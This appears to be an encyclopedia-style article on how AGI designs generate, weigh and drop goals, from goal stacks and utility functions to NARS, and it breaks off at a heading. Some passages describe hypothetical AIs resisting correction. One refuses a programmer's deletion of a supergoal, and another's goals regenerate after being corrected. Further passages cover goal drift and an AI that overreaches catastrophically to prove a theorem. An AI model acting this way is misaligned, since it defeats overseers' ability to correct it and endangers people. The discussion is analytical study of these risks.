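# Distributed goal management in artificial general intelligence

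## What managing goals involves, and how the dispute began

Goal management means generating, weighing, selecting, maintaining and dropping goals. Any agent that could usefully do more than one thing has to manage its goals, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and act across roughly the range of tasks that people handle, has to do so all the time. Researchers disagree about where in the machine this should happen. The more familiar answer is a single mechanism, such as a goal stack (a list of goals with the current one on top) or a utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes). The rival answer is distributed goal management, in which many interacting parts jointly determine what the machine pursues. A goal, in the sense both sides need, is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour serves to bring about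 or maintain, whether or not any part of the system contains a statement of it.

A household robot might have to recharge its battery, which is down to a fifth, tidy the toys covering the living-room floor, and answer someone in the kitchen who asks whether the oven is still on. It needs its only set of wheels for all three tasks.

Something has to turn each of these demands into a goal (generating). The battery monitor, for example, reports only a voltage, which has to become "be on the charger". Something also has to settle how much a battery at a fifth of its charge matters compared with an oven that may be hot (weighing), and then send the wheels one way (selecting). If the robot heads for the kitchen and passes a toy truck, something has to keep it on its errand, or it will stop to pick up the truck (maintaining). If the person then calls out "never mind, it's off", something has to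 end the errand (dropping). Otherwise, the robot could still be in the kitchen doorway an hour later with a flat battery.

Roboticists have divided the work in similar ways. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011), which also starts from a household robot, distinguishes between encoding drives (representing the system's needs), generating particular goals from those drives, and selecting which goals to act on. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) uses an imaginary robot nursemaid and treats scheduling deliberation as a separate task, alongside assessing motives and planning. This task is easy to overlook, but it matters because deliberation takes time, and the household robot's battery drains while it thinks about the oven.

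At any moment the robot also has a motivational state, which is the relative strength of everything that pushes it towards one action or another. Explicit goals contribute to this state, as does anything else that influences behaviour, such as a reflex to turn towards voices. *A Habit System for an Interactive Robot* (Hsiao and Roy, 2005) describes a physical robot of this kind, whose habit system triggers actions automatically from internal and external context. The effect is homeostatic, in that the system balances the robot's physical needs against other things, including its dealings with people. Hsiao and Roy call the system's goals implicit. The robot looks after itself as if it had a goal of doing so, but this apparent goal arises from how its habits interact.

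### Where each job can sit

Each of the five jobs can sit in one part of the household robot or across many.

| Job | In one part | Across many parts |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | One module reads all the sensors and writes every new goal | Battery monitor, camera and speech recogniser each raise their own demand |
| Weighing | One formula scores all three demands | Each demand grows or shrinks with its own sensor's readings |
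| Selecting | One module names the next action | The demands push on the motors directly, and the strongest combination wins |
| Maintaining | A shared list keeps the goal until something strikes it off | Each part carries on for as long as its own trigger lasts |
| Dropping | One deletion ends the errand everywhere | The pull towards the errand fades, part by part |

A designer can choose a column for each row independently, which already allows 32 designs. Billy Brown (1998), in *RE: Singularity: AI Morality*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, wanted any number of mechanisms to suggest goals and a single system to choose among them. The reverse is equally feasible. The householder types in a list of chores, so that every goal comes from one place, and separate behaviours then compete for control of the wheels. Even within one architecture, a single job can be done either way. Coddington,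 in *Motivations for MADbot*, models goal generation for a Mars rover twice. One version keeps the rover's motivations separate from the planner, the program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The other builds them implicitly into the planner's model of its domain.

A system can do some of these jobs centrally and distribute others, so "centralised" and "distributed" are too coarse as labels for whole systems, and three categories are more useful. A design has a *dedicated* goal mechanism if an identifiable part has the job of managing goals and the other parts follow it. The household robot would then read "answer the person" off the top of a list and turn its wheels towards the kitchen. A design is *partly distributed* if it has explicit goals, or an arbiter, but many other components set the priorities. An arbiter receives the components' demands and picks the action,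 without having goals of its own. A component is anything that contributes to the motivational state, from a single drive or network unit to a whole agent. In a partly distributed robot, the battery monitor and the speech recogniser would each submit a bid, and the arbiter would steer the robot according to the highest one.

In a *fully distributed* design, no part stores the goals or makes the final choice. Low charge biases the wheels towards the dock, and the voice biases the head and loudspeaker towards the kitchen. The robot may therefore answer the voice while rolling off to charge, although no component represented that plan. It may also shuttle between the dock and the toys until the battery dies. Most of the disagreement is about which of these outcomes to expect.

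### One goal system, several, or none

An early exchange in the dispute took place on the Extropians list in December 1998. Brown claimed that people have several systems for deciding what to do next, while an AI has only one goal system and therefore no conflicting motivations. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked how he could know this, since AI researchers had already written many programs with conflicting goal systems and an executive module to resolve the conflicts. Brown then recast the claim as advice to designers. He argued that an AI with one selecting system, and one mechanism enforcing all its constraints, would have a "unified will". It might still face dilemmas, through conflicting goals or limited information, but it would never knowingly break its own ethics, because the same rules would govern every decision. Hanson replied that there was no obvious reason either to copy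 the human arrangement or to avoid it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who was designing his own AI architecture, sided with Brown. He was happy for an AI to have multiple goals and multiple intuitions, but he would need an extremely good reason to give it more than one goal *system*, because he thought the risk was too great. A week earlier, however, Yudkowsky (1998) had raised a doubt about whether design could settle the matter. Brown had suggested an AI that has one arbitrary top-level goal and stops running once it reaches that goal. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that the goal architecture they program is the one the AI actually uses. The AI might reason directly from the top goal to an action, bypassing the subgoal machinery, and this could easily lead to goals that the machinery does not record at all.

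Ten weeks later he also gave up the single goal system. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagines two AIs that have the same architecture but get their goals differently. The first, which he assigns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has a built-in goal of maximising joy, with no recorded justification. The second has what Yudkowsky called an Interim Goal System, which derives its goal by reasoning. A month later, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that such an AI needs no initial goals; it starts only from the assumption that in any choice some option is the most correct. At first the two AIs make practically the same choices but report different reasons for them.

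Then both AIs redesign themselves, and the goal system is among the first things they discard. Yudkowsky wrote that he had realised that same day that an AI does not need one. A goal is a cached piece of problem-solving logic that links a class of facts to a class of choices, so that the machine need not work out the link each time. For the household robot, "be on the charger when the battery is low" saves it from reasoning again about what happens when the battery runs out. A cleverer machine might replace a crude cache with a better one. The AI with justified goals can then carry its logic across, provided it thinks the consequences through first (if it does not, it shuts down). The AI with the built-in goal has no such logic, so it may take "maximise joy" for an artefact of bad caching and drop it. If it keeps running, it may assemble a new goal from a knowledge base that nobody designed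 for the purpose.

Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the difference. The first was that the second AI's goals are distributed through its knowledge base and reasoning methods, so if something knocks out the visible goal, the rest can rebuild it. The other three reasons support the first. The goals reduce to simple links in a chain of reasoning, they are not special cases that distort the architecture, and they are declared as thoughts, which survive a change of architecture better than the code that does the thinking. Yudkowsky (1999) summarized the argument as "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates" in *Summary: Comparative AI disasters*, written half an hour later.

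This is a thought experiment about machines that nobody had built, and Yudkowsky conceded that with any competent designer, either AI would have called for advice before touching its goal system. The logic is sound within limits. A robot that knows why it charges can work out the charging rule again if the rule is deleted, but only while the premises survive, including whatever makes tidying and answering matter in the first place. The post does not discuss the risk that a robot able to recover a goal after an accident may also recover it after a deliberate correction.

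Brown (1999), in *RE: Comparative AI disasters*, answered the same morning. He could see merit in the approach for a superintelligence or a distributed consciousness, but much less for a small, concentrated mind. He had been assuming a single goal representation system, alongside a central model of the world and a reasoning engine made of specialised modules. The central goal store kept the modules coordinated. When one module adopts a subgoal, all the others can read it and act on it, and when a goal disappears, every module working on it soon detects the change. In the household robot, this is the "never mind" problem. Deleting the errand from a shared list makes the robot turn back, but without such a list the speech module may drop the errand while the navigation module drives on to the kitchen.

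Yudkowsky was defending the survival of a goal through damage and redesign, while Brown was defending coordination from one moment to the next. A system could have either property without the other. In Brown's sketch, the goal store starts out empty and is filled by an implicit goal of the reasoning system, to "figure out what to do next", so even the centralised design had at least one goal outside the goal system.

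Robotics later supplied some evidence for Brown's view. Hanheide, Hawes and colleagues (2010) ran an integrated robot system with and without a dedicated framework for generating and managing goals. They concluded that the framework was worth having because it simplified the problems left to the other mechanisms that produce behaviour and made goal-directed behaviour more robust in a changing environment. But removing the framework from a robot is a poor test of how well a robot designed to work without one would perform.

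### Novamente and the drifting goal

Yudkowsky's position changed after February 1999. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, by then writing as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, he scorned the idea of several conflicting top-level goals, though he allowed that subgoals could form networks, loops or whatever order best mirrored reality. By 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* presented a design with one goal, Friendliness, at the top of a hierarchy.

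In *Novamente goal system*, Ben Goertzel (2002) contrasted his own AGI project, Novamente, with Yudkowsky's hierarchical design, in which the AI pursues other goals only to the extent that it believes doing so serves Friendliness. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy, but its designers could approximate one by increasing the activation of the Friendliness goal and encouraging the system to treat other goals as subgoals of Friendliness. Hierarchy was therefore a matter of degree, which designers could adjust within a partly distributed system.

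Goertzel doubted that either version would hold. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will modify itself in the service of Friendliness, and so will probably stay friendly. But if one modification leaves the AI slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it will make the next one by that worse standard, and the errors can compound. The AI's notion of friendliness might also shift through a series of successful changes, without any errors. This is called goal drift, a change over time in what a system actually pursues, without a decision by its designers.

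One might add a second goal, never to let the concept of Friendliness change much. Goertzel thought this would be very difficult to ensure, because every concept in such a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. For example, the household robot might have a permanent instruction to keep the room tidy, but relearn what counts as rubbish from a month of emptying wastepaper baskets. It could then throw out a child's drawings even though the wording of its stored goal had not changed. Goertzel tentatively suggested keeping an AI in constant contact with friendly humans. People who talk to each other often tend to keep their concepts aligned, and he thought an AI might do the same, though he did not claim that this would be enough. His essay on AI morality likewise proposed to instil values through his combination of explicit programming and teaching by experience.

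The disagreement is curious when compared with the 1999 post, because both men thought a goal consists mainly of its connections to everything else the machine knows. Yudkowsky inferred that a goal can recover from damage, while Goertzel inferred that it can drift. They may both be right, since wide connections protect a goal against damage in one place but expose it to slow change everywhere. Which effect would dominate in a real system is hard to determine by reasoning alone, as Goertzel admitted in remarks quoted in *Re: supergoal stability* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He wrote that the stability of a complex system is very hard to predict from first principles, and that everyone in the debate was offering only heuristic arguments, like those people made about the weather before they knew about chaos.

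### A name for the mechanism

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, approached the problem from human psychology. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, described a motivational system made of modules underneath the intelligence. He argued that an AI that understood its own modules could override them, so its first motives would quite probably not determine its final ones. That October he proposed building small cognitive systems with different motivational systems, separate from the immediate goal stack, and observing how stable they were in simple virtual worlds. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, replied that a stable and friendly motivational system was the very hard part, and that looking for one by trial and error would probably get everyone killed.

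Six years later, Loosemore (2011) gave an account of stability in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*. He describes motivation as the work of "a diffuse collection of agents" held steady by a very large number of mutually reinforcing constraints. He argues that a cosmic ray striking the hardware could no more give such a machine new, violent motives than it could give a person a working third arm. He also claims that an AGI that began with empathy for humans would keep its motives through any redesign of itself, which is not easy to reconcile with what he wrote in 2005. The claim about damage is close to Yudkowsky's regenerating goal, and both rest on an argument and an analogy.

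In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) named the disputed part of the machine the "motivation and goal management (MGM) system". In the logic-based designs he attacked, this system holds written goal statements, machinery for breaking them into subgoals, and an expected utility function for ranking states of the world. He traced the pattern to the goal-planning programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the early 1960s. In his own alternative, the MGM system would run on the same distributed process as the machine's thinking, in which many small elements adjust to one another under weak constraints, and would rely far less on explicit goal statements.

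He kept the name for both, which leaves two questions open. The first is whether many parts, none of them in charge, can produce coherent goals that people can still correct. The second is whether such a machine lacks a goal-governing mechanism or has one spread so widely that nobody can locate it.

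## Goal stacks, goal memories and utility functions

The best-known dedicated mechanism comes from the General Problem Solver (GPS), the program in which Newell and Simon developed means-ends analysis. GPS compares the current state with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It then looks for an operator (an action, or in logic a rule) that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator can be applied in the current state, GPS applies it and compares again. Otherwise, GPS makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and runs the same procedure on that subgoal before returning to the original goal.

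*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary of the theory, shows the end of one GPS run. Goal 12 is to transform the current formula, "(P or Q) and R", into the target, "(Q or P) and R". Their left halves differ, so goal 13 is to reduce that difference, and goal 14 is to apply rule R1, which swaps the two sides of an "or". Goal 15 is to bring the left half into the form that R1 requires, which it already has, so GPS makes the swap. Goal 16 is to transform the result into the target, and the run ends because the two are now identical.

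While GPS works on goal 15, goals 12, 13 and 14 are waiting. A stack is a simple way to track them. Putting a subgoal on top ("pushing" it) suspends the goal beneath, and taking it off after success ("popping" it) returns control to that goal. According to *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002), early work on means-ends analysis assumed that old goals would be available when needed. Special goal structures became explicit later, in cognitive architectures, which are general-purpose computer models of human thought. Two of these, Soar and ACT-R, had a goal stack.

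Suppose the household robot is tidying the living room when the person in the kitchen asks about the oven.

| What happens | Stack afterwards, top goal first |
|---|---|
| The person asks; the robot pushes a goal | answer the person / tidy the toys |
| The robot cannot see the oven dial from here | be in the kitchen / answer the person / tidy the toys |
| A toy truck blocks the doorway | clear the doorway / be in the kitchen / answer the person / tidy the toys |
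| The robot shoves the truck aside and pops | be in the kitchen / answer the person / tidy the toys |
| The robot drives through and pops | answer the person / tidy the toys |
| The robot reads the dial, answers and pops | tidy the toys |

The robot then goes back to the toys because "tidy the toys" is now the top entry. It never weighed tidying the toys against keeping its battery charged. A stack selects and maintains goals, but another mechanism has to weigh them against each other.

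### Weighing by expected utility

The usual candidate is a utility function, combined with a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is its utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

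Suppose the robot's designer assigns a utility of −30 to a flat battery, −100 to an hour with the oven on and the question unanswered, and 0 to everything else. If the robot goes to the kitchen first, there is a 20% chance that its battery will die on the way back, so the expected utility is 0.2 × (−30) = −6. If it charges first, there is a 10% chance that the oven is on, so the expected utility is 0.1 × (−100) = −10. The robot therefore goes to the kitchen first. If a weaker battery raised the chance of running flat to 50%, the kitchen trip would have an expected utility of −15, and the robot would charge first. The designer doesn't have to specify the order of the errands, because it follows from the utilities and the probabilities.

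In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky gives the same rule in words and builds U(o) out of separate top-level goals, or supergoals. U(o) is the sum, over all supergoals, of how far the outcome fulfils each supergoal multiplied by that supergoal's desirability. Subgoals do not appear in the rule. In 1999 Yudkowsky had described goals in general as cached problem-solving logic. By 2001 he described subgoals as caches that save the machine from recalculating the route from every action to the supergoals, and he treated supergoals as the source of all desirability.

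His numerical example shows how an event gets its desirability from what it leads to. An AI rates the desirability of doing A at 23.75 and of not doing A at 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 83% of that, or 12.29. If one of A's consequences then loses value and A's worth drops to 10.06, E's worth drops to 8.35 without anyone having to edit E.

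In the design that Yudkowsky recommended, the only supergoal was Friendliness, his term for behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them. Yudkowsky called it an incorrect hack to add self-improvement as a second supergoal with a large weight, even if the programmers want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself. They want this only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, so the AI should pursue self-improvement for the same reason. Friendliness never has to overrule another goal in this design, because a plan that does not lead to Friendliness has no desirability.

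Desirability does not automatically pass from a goal to its subgoals. Speaking an answer usually informs the person in the kitchen. Saying "yes" without looking at the dial is a quick way to speak an answer, but it informs nobody. A sound goal system would therefore give it no value, even though each link in the chain looks good by itself.

### What a single place for goals buys

If the robot is pushing a truck, an engineer can read the reason from the stack. The robot has to clear the doorway to get to the kitchen, where it has to answer somebody. If the engineer deletes "answer the person" and the two entries above it, the robot goes back to the toys. The utility function is just as easy to edit. If the engineer changes the value of a flat battery from −30 to −60, the score of the kitchen trip falls from −6 to −12, and the robot charges first.

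An explicit list of goals also lets people find problems by reasoning before they build the machine. Yudkowsky considered an AI that has three supergoals and is certain of all of them. A programmer proposes to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three goals if it refuses, but for only two if it agrees. Refusing serves its current goals better, so it blocks the change. The AI has a reason to stop anyone from editing its goals, even though the programmer can easily read them.

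Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its stored supergoals as uncertain hypotheses about what Friendliness really is, and the programmers' statements as evidence. In his example, the AI is 90% sure that an action X is Friendly, and it expects the programmers to object to most unFriendly actions but almost never to a Friendly one. A single objection then raises the probability that X is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%, which gives the AI a reason to accept the correction. However, Yudkowsky warned that calling a weight a probability does not make it one. If certain signals simply move the weights up and down, those signals become the real goal, and the AI will protect that goal just as stubbornly.

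### Where it breaks

The stack works poorly when demands arrive in the wrong order. If the battery alarm goes off while the robot is clearing the doorway, pushing "charge" on top leaves the person waiting for an hour, while putting it at the bottom risks a flat battery. A designer can add a rule for reordering entries, but then the rule manages the priorities and the stack only stores them. Entries also become outdated. A child may take the truck away while the robot charges, so the robot has to check whether each suspended goal still makes sense.

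A utility function can rank the battery and the oven whenever they come up, but only if it covers the situation. A designer who assigned a value to a flat battery may not have assigned one to waking a child asleep among the toys. Even a complete function would take too much computation to apply in full. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not search far enough to trace most positions to a win or a loss. It therefore counted pieces and evaluated positions, although only winning matters in chess. He conceded that any working mind would have to complicate the neat formula with such shortcuts.

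The shortcuts can fail even when the supergoal is right. An AI may value human life and know that heavy objects fall, but still drop a refrigerator from a third-storey window onto somebody if it checks that decision no more carefully than a decision to open a bottle of Coke. Yudkowsky expected such errors to become rarer as AIs grew more intelligent, and to appear first as harmless mishaps in the laboratory.

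A wrong goal at the top is worse, because greater intelligence then serves the wrong end. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who give an AI the sole supergoal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The AI could convert the solar system into computing hardware to get the proof, killing everyone in the process. The programmers wanted the proof as a subgoal, so that somebody could read it, and did not want six billion people to die for it. Making it the supergoal removed that context. Loosemore later criticized designs of this type for the same dependence on explicit goal statements.

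### Nested goals without a stack

Even if a system uses utilities to weigh its goals, it may still seem to need a stack to keep nested goals in order. Psychologists have used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to test this idea in people. The player must move a tower of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move four disks from peg A to peg C in the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to get disk 4, the largest, to C. Disk 3 is in the way, so it has to go to B first. That requires moving disk 2 to C, which requires moving disk 1 to B. The player can move disk 1 immediately. The other three goals have to wait, and the player needs them again in reverse order, which is the order in which a stack returns them.

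Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere reported that the timing of people's moves on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle confirmed specific predictions of ACT-R about how people manage goals. On four-disk problems, players took 9.7 seconds over the first move, 6.6 over the ninth and 5.4 over the thirteenth, and mostly between 2 and 3 seconds over the rest. The long pauses came when players had to plan how to free the next large disk, and they got shorter as fewer disks remained. But the experimenters had given the players a hint to concentrate on the larger disks first, and they acknowledged that appropriate instructions can more or less guarantee that people use goal structures on this puzzle.

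ACT-R's own designers, Anderson and Lebiere, also had doubts, writing in 1998 that they were not "particularly sanguine" about a stack that keeps every goal perfectly in order. John Anderson and Scott Douglass (2001) then modelled the Tower of Hanoi without the stack, storing goals as ordinary items in memory. In their model, a goal's activation (a measure of how easily it can be retrieved) declines while the goal is unused, and can fall so low that the player cannot retrieve it at all. The model still kept part of the stack's structure, because each subgoal had a pointer to its parent goal. A player could therefore fail to retrieve the right goal but could not retrieve a wrong one by mistake.

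Altmann and Trafton removed the pointers as well. In their model, behaviour follows whichever goal is most active in memory at the moment. The activation of a goal is

m = ln(n/√T)

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since it was formed. Retrieving a goal often makes it more active, and age makes it less so. A goal that is four times as old needs twice as many retrievals to be equally active.

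To set a new goal, a person retrieves it repeatedly, about ten times a second in the model, until it is more active than the old ones. If we count *T* in tenths of a second, half a second of rehearsal gives *n* = 5, and activation falls to zero, the point at which the goal is lost, after 2.5 seconds. With a second and a half, *n* is 15 and the goal lasts for 22.5 seconds. But rehearsing for longer is not always better, because a strong goal interferes with later ones. Random noise also raises and lowers every activation, so a strong old goal is sometimes more active than the new one. Altmann and Trafton calculated that when a new goal arises about every seven seconds, as it did in the puzzle data, one to two seconds of rehearsal per goal is roughly best. On planning moves, people took 2.4 seconds per goal, which leaves some time for working out the next subgoal.

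To recall an older goal despite interference from newer ones, a person needs a cue, which is something they noticed together with the goal before suspending it and notice again now. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks can serve as cues. Moving disk 1 uncovers disk 2, and seeing disk 2 reminds the person of the goal of moving it to C. The puzzle can thus supply the order that a stack would have stored.

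Altmann and Trafton built a simulation on these principles and fitted it to the earlier timing data. It accounted for 99% of the variance in move times on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk problems. The stack model of Anderson and Lebiere fitted the times equally well, so the times alone are not enough to choose between the two models. When Altmann and Trafton disabled goal retrieval, their simulation had to plan afresh wherever its rules of thumb did not apply, and it accounted for only 52% of the variance on five-disk problems.

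The errors distinguished the two models. Altmann and Trafton fitted their simulation to the times and then, without changing it further, used it to predict the average number of moves people would need.

| Moves needed | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 15 | 31 |
| Stack model | 15 | 31 |
| Activation model | 17.7 | 50.6 |
| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The stack model always finds the shortest solution because it has no source of error. A modeler could add errors by hand, but the activation model produced roughly the right number of errors, and their steep rise from four disks to five, without further adjustment. This is good evidence that people can manage nested goals with ordinary memory, but it comes from a single puzzle, and Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that the players used the disks as cues.

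### Interruptions, and the case for a goal store

Interruptions provide a more direct test. *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains that a goal on ACT-R's stack does not decay, so a person should be able to resume it immediately and without error, however long the interruption. In *Interruption of the tower of London task*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people without warning while they solved simple problems in the Tower of London, a related puzzle. People took extra time to return to the suspended goal, and the delay was greater when the interruption was longer or the interrupting task was more complex. Hodgetts and Jones concluded that the ordinary slowdown from switching tasks could not explain the results.

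Altmann and Trafton had also predicted that people would resume more easily if they had a moment to link the goal to a cue before the interruption began, for example while the phone was still ringing. In separate experiments by Hodgetts and Jones (2006), people given such a moment did resume faster. Resuming became harder when the experimenters changed the visual cues after the interruption. If people stored their goals in a perfect stack, neither change would affect how easily they resumed.

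Some evidence seems to favour a special memory for goals. People remember a script better if they intend to act it out than if they will only watch it. Altmann and Trafton replied that the original experiment left people two seconds between learning which script was theirs and taking the memory test, enough to rehearse a short phrase at least once. They predicted that the advantage would shrink if people had less time to rehearse, but they did not simulate the experiment. They also admitted that their model cannot explain why people sometimes find it harder to return to a goal they have just left, even though a recent goal should be more active; the stack does not explain this either.

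Defenders of a dedicated goal mechanism can give up the stack but keep a separate place for the current goal. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues' *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* describes a version of ACT-R with a specialised goal module alongside modules for memory, perception and movement, and links these modules to distinct regions of the cortex. Each module puts information into a buffer, a small store that the system's if-then rules can read. A buffer could hold the current goal while ordinary memory holds the suspended ones, so the evidence from interruptions counts against the stack much more than against the buffer.

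*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) claims that particular brain areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, are specialized for selecting, holding and monitoring goals. In this account, each goal is a distributed representation that links an outcome that matters to the person with plans for action and ways of judging progress. A brain could therefore have areas dedicated to goals without storing any goal as a single entry.

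O'Reilly and colleagues' account is also hard to reconcile with a single utility function. They propose, with support from a computational model, that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but that once they are engaged in it, they mainly value progress towards it. Someone who would never have chosen to spend three hours on solitaire may find it very hard to stop after the first game. If this is right, the same person applies two different standards of value at different times. That may be a sensible way to avoid endless second thoughts, but a fixed ranking of outcomes would not describe it well.

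An engineer could still give a machine a perfect goal stack, since computers do not forget as people do. The human evidence shows only that nested goals do not require one. Altmann and Trafton even saw an advantage in forgetting, because a system whose goals fade has to reconsider from time to time what it is doing.

A household robot built on their model would still have explicit goals and would act on one at a time. But its priorities would depend on its recent history and on what it saw, which makes the design partly distributed. It might remember the toys when it passed a toy truck, and forget to recharge until it saw the dock. An engineer couldn't cancel an errand just by popping it off a stack, because a cancelled goal stays in memory until it fades, and the right cue could bring it back.

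## Designs in which many goals share attention

In Altmann and Trafton's model, a person's goals compete to be remembered. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has built an AGI system, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), in which goals compete for processing time. Wang assumes that a general-purpose system never has enough knowledge or computing power for everything it has to do, because its hardware is finite and new tasks, including unforeseen kinds, can arrive at any moment.

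Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, argue that the expected-utility rule is the wrong model for such a system. The rule needs a complete list of possible actions, a probability for every outcome, a value for every state, and enough time to calculate the result. NARS instead considers one candidate goal at a time and decides whether to pursue it.

### How a goal gets its weight

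NARS stores knowledge as statements, and each statement has a truth-value ⟨f; c⟩ that summarises the evidence. If w⁺ is the amount of evidence for a statement and w is the total amount of evidence, then

f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k)

where k is a constant, usually 1. The frequency f is the share of the evidence that is favourable, and the confidence c approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. If the household robot has driven to the kitchen nine times to answer a question and succeeded eight times, the statement "driving to the kitchen leads to an answer" has a frequency of 0.89 and a confidence of 0.9.

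A goal is a statement that the system tries to make true, such as "the battery is charged". Each goal has a desire-value, also a pair ⟨f; c⟩. Wang defines the desire-value of S as the truth-value of S ⇒ D ("if S, then D"), where D is a state in which all the system's goals are satisfied. D is a theoretical device that lets NARS calculate with desires by the same rules as with beliefs. NARS does not store D or a description of it.

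Some goals come from a designer or user, and NARS derives the rest. If it has the goal Q and believes that P leads to Q, it derives P as a new goal. The standard deduction rule combines ⟨f₁; c₁⟩ and ⟨f₂; c₂⟩ into ⟨f₁f₂; f₁f₂c₁c₂⟩, so a derived goal usually starts out weaker than the goal it came from.

A new goal does not lead straight to action. NARS first merges it with any desire-value that the same event already has, by pooling the evidence. According to Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, the system then pursues the event only if

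d = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5 > T

where T is a threshold that sets how cautious the system is. A d of 0.5 means that the evidence is balanced or absent. If the event passes the threshold and isn't already happening, NARS either executes it, if it is an operation such as turning the wheels, or derives further goals that might bring it about.

Each goal also has a priority between 0 and 1, which governs its share of processing. Priority decays with time, though various things can raise it again, and NARS discards the items with the lowest priority when it runs out of room. The exact mechanism varies between implementations. In the simplest kind of lottery, the chance that goal *i* gets the next turn is

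P(i) = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

where the sum runs over the priorities of all the goals. A goal can therefore have a high desire-value and still wait a long time for its turn.

### The robot's three demands

Suppose the robot's three goals (charge the battery, answer the person, tidy the toys) all have the desire-value ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩. The voice from the kitchen has raised the priority of answering to 0.8, while charging has 0.5 and tidying 0.2. Answering then has a 53% chance of getting the next cycle, charging 33% and tidying 13%.

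If answering is selected, NARS pairs it with one relevant belief, "driving to the kitchen leads to an answer", with a truth-value of ⟨0.9; 0.9⟩. This produces a new goal, "drive to the kitchen", with a desire-value of ⟨0.9; 0.73⟩. Its d is 0.79, so with a threshold of 0.6 the robot will set off as soon as this goal is selected. The battery and the toys have had no influence so far.

But the robot may attend to charging first. It believes, with a truth-value of ⟨0.8; 0.9⟩, that a trip to the kitchen leads to a flat battery, and this counts as evidence against the trip.

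| Goal considered | Evidence for the trip | Evidence against | Desire-value of the trip | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 2.42 | 0.27 | ⟨0.90; 0.73⟩ | 0.79 |
| Charging | 0.37 | 1.47 | ⟨0.20; 0.65⟩ | 0.31 |
| Both | 2.79 | 1.74 | ⟨0.62; 0.82⟩ | 0.59 |

When NARS takes both goals into account, d falls just below the threshold and the robot stays where it is. NARS compromises between conflicting goals in this way, and the result depends on which of them it considers before it acts. More thought would generally give a better-informed decision, but the battery drains in the meantime.

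Of the five jobs, selecting is the closest to being centralized, because the same rule and threshold apply to every goal. Even so, Wang and Hammer say that no separate module makes the decisions, and nothing in NARS has to compare all the goals. Generating and weighing depend on which beliefs come up, while maintaining and dropping depend mostly on how priorities rise and decay. Wang's lecture notes, *Goal and Operation*, describe one system-wide influence, a running measure of the system's satisfaction with its recent tasks, which adjusts the desire-value of each concept that becomes active.

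Hahm and colleagues give two demonstrations. In one, NARS has the goal of reaching a finish line, meets an obstacle and derives the goal of jumping over it. In the other, NARS is controlling a vehicle when its goals suddenly conflict. Both show the mechanism working, but on tasks much simpler than managing a household.

### Avoiding an event

To handle the battery row in the table, the system must represent something the robot should avoid. NARS programmers have usually written "avoid G" as the goal "not G". *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. In its example, pressing a button is usually followed by no pain (frequency 0.9), but pressing it while a light is on is often followed by pain (frequency 0.7). A system with the goal "no pain" infers that pressing the button is a good way to achieve that goal. It may press the button even when the light is on, because 0.9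 is greater than 0.7. Similarly, a household robot with the goal "no collision" might drive around the room because driving is usually followed by no collision.

Xu's remedy is a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, whose evidence counts directly against the event. If pain is an anti-goal and pressing leads to pain, pressing becomes an anti-goal too. But if pressing is usually followed by no pain, that alone no longer gives the system a reason to press. Sometimes a system has to act to prevent something, so Xu adds a "prevent" operation, which requires evidence about what happens both when the system acts and when it does nothing.

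Xu tested the rules on four small cases, each lasting 160 cycles. For the first 80 cycles, the system tried both pressing and not pressing a button, and then its derived goals took control. It pressed when pressing brought food or prevented pain, and did not press when pressing brought pain or prevented food. Xu presents this as a check on the rules, not as an evaluation of a full NARS system. He also notes that Wang's book on the logic does not specify how to calculate desire-values for particular goal rules, which is a notable gap in such a carefully defined system.

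Xu notes another difference between NARS and designs that maximise reward. A reward maximiser may take an action with a bad expected result because every alternative is worse, whereas NARS acts only if an operation has enough support of its own, and otherwise does nothing. This default makes sense when the robot is unsure whether to move a vase. It works less well when both errands fall just short of the threshold, because the robot then stays idle while its battery runs down.

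### When derived goals come loose

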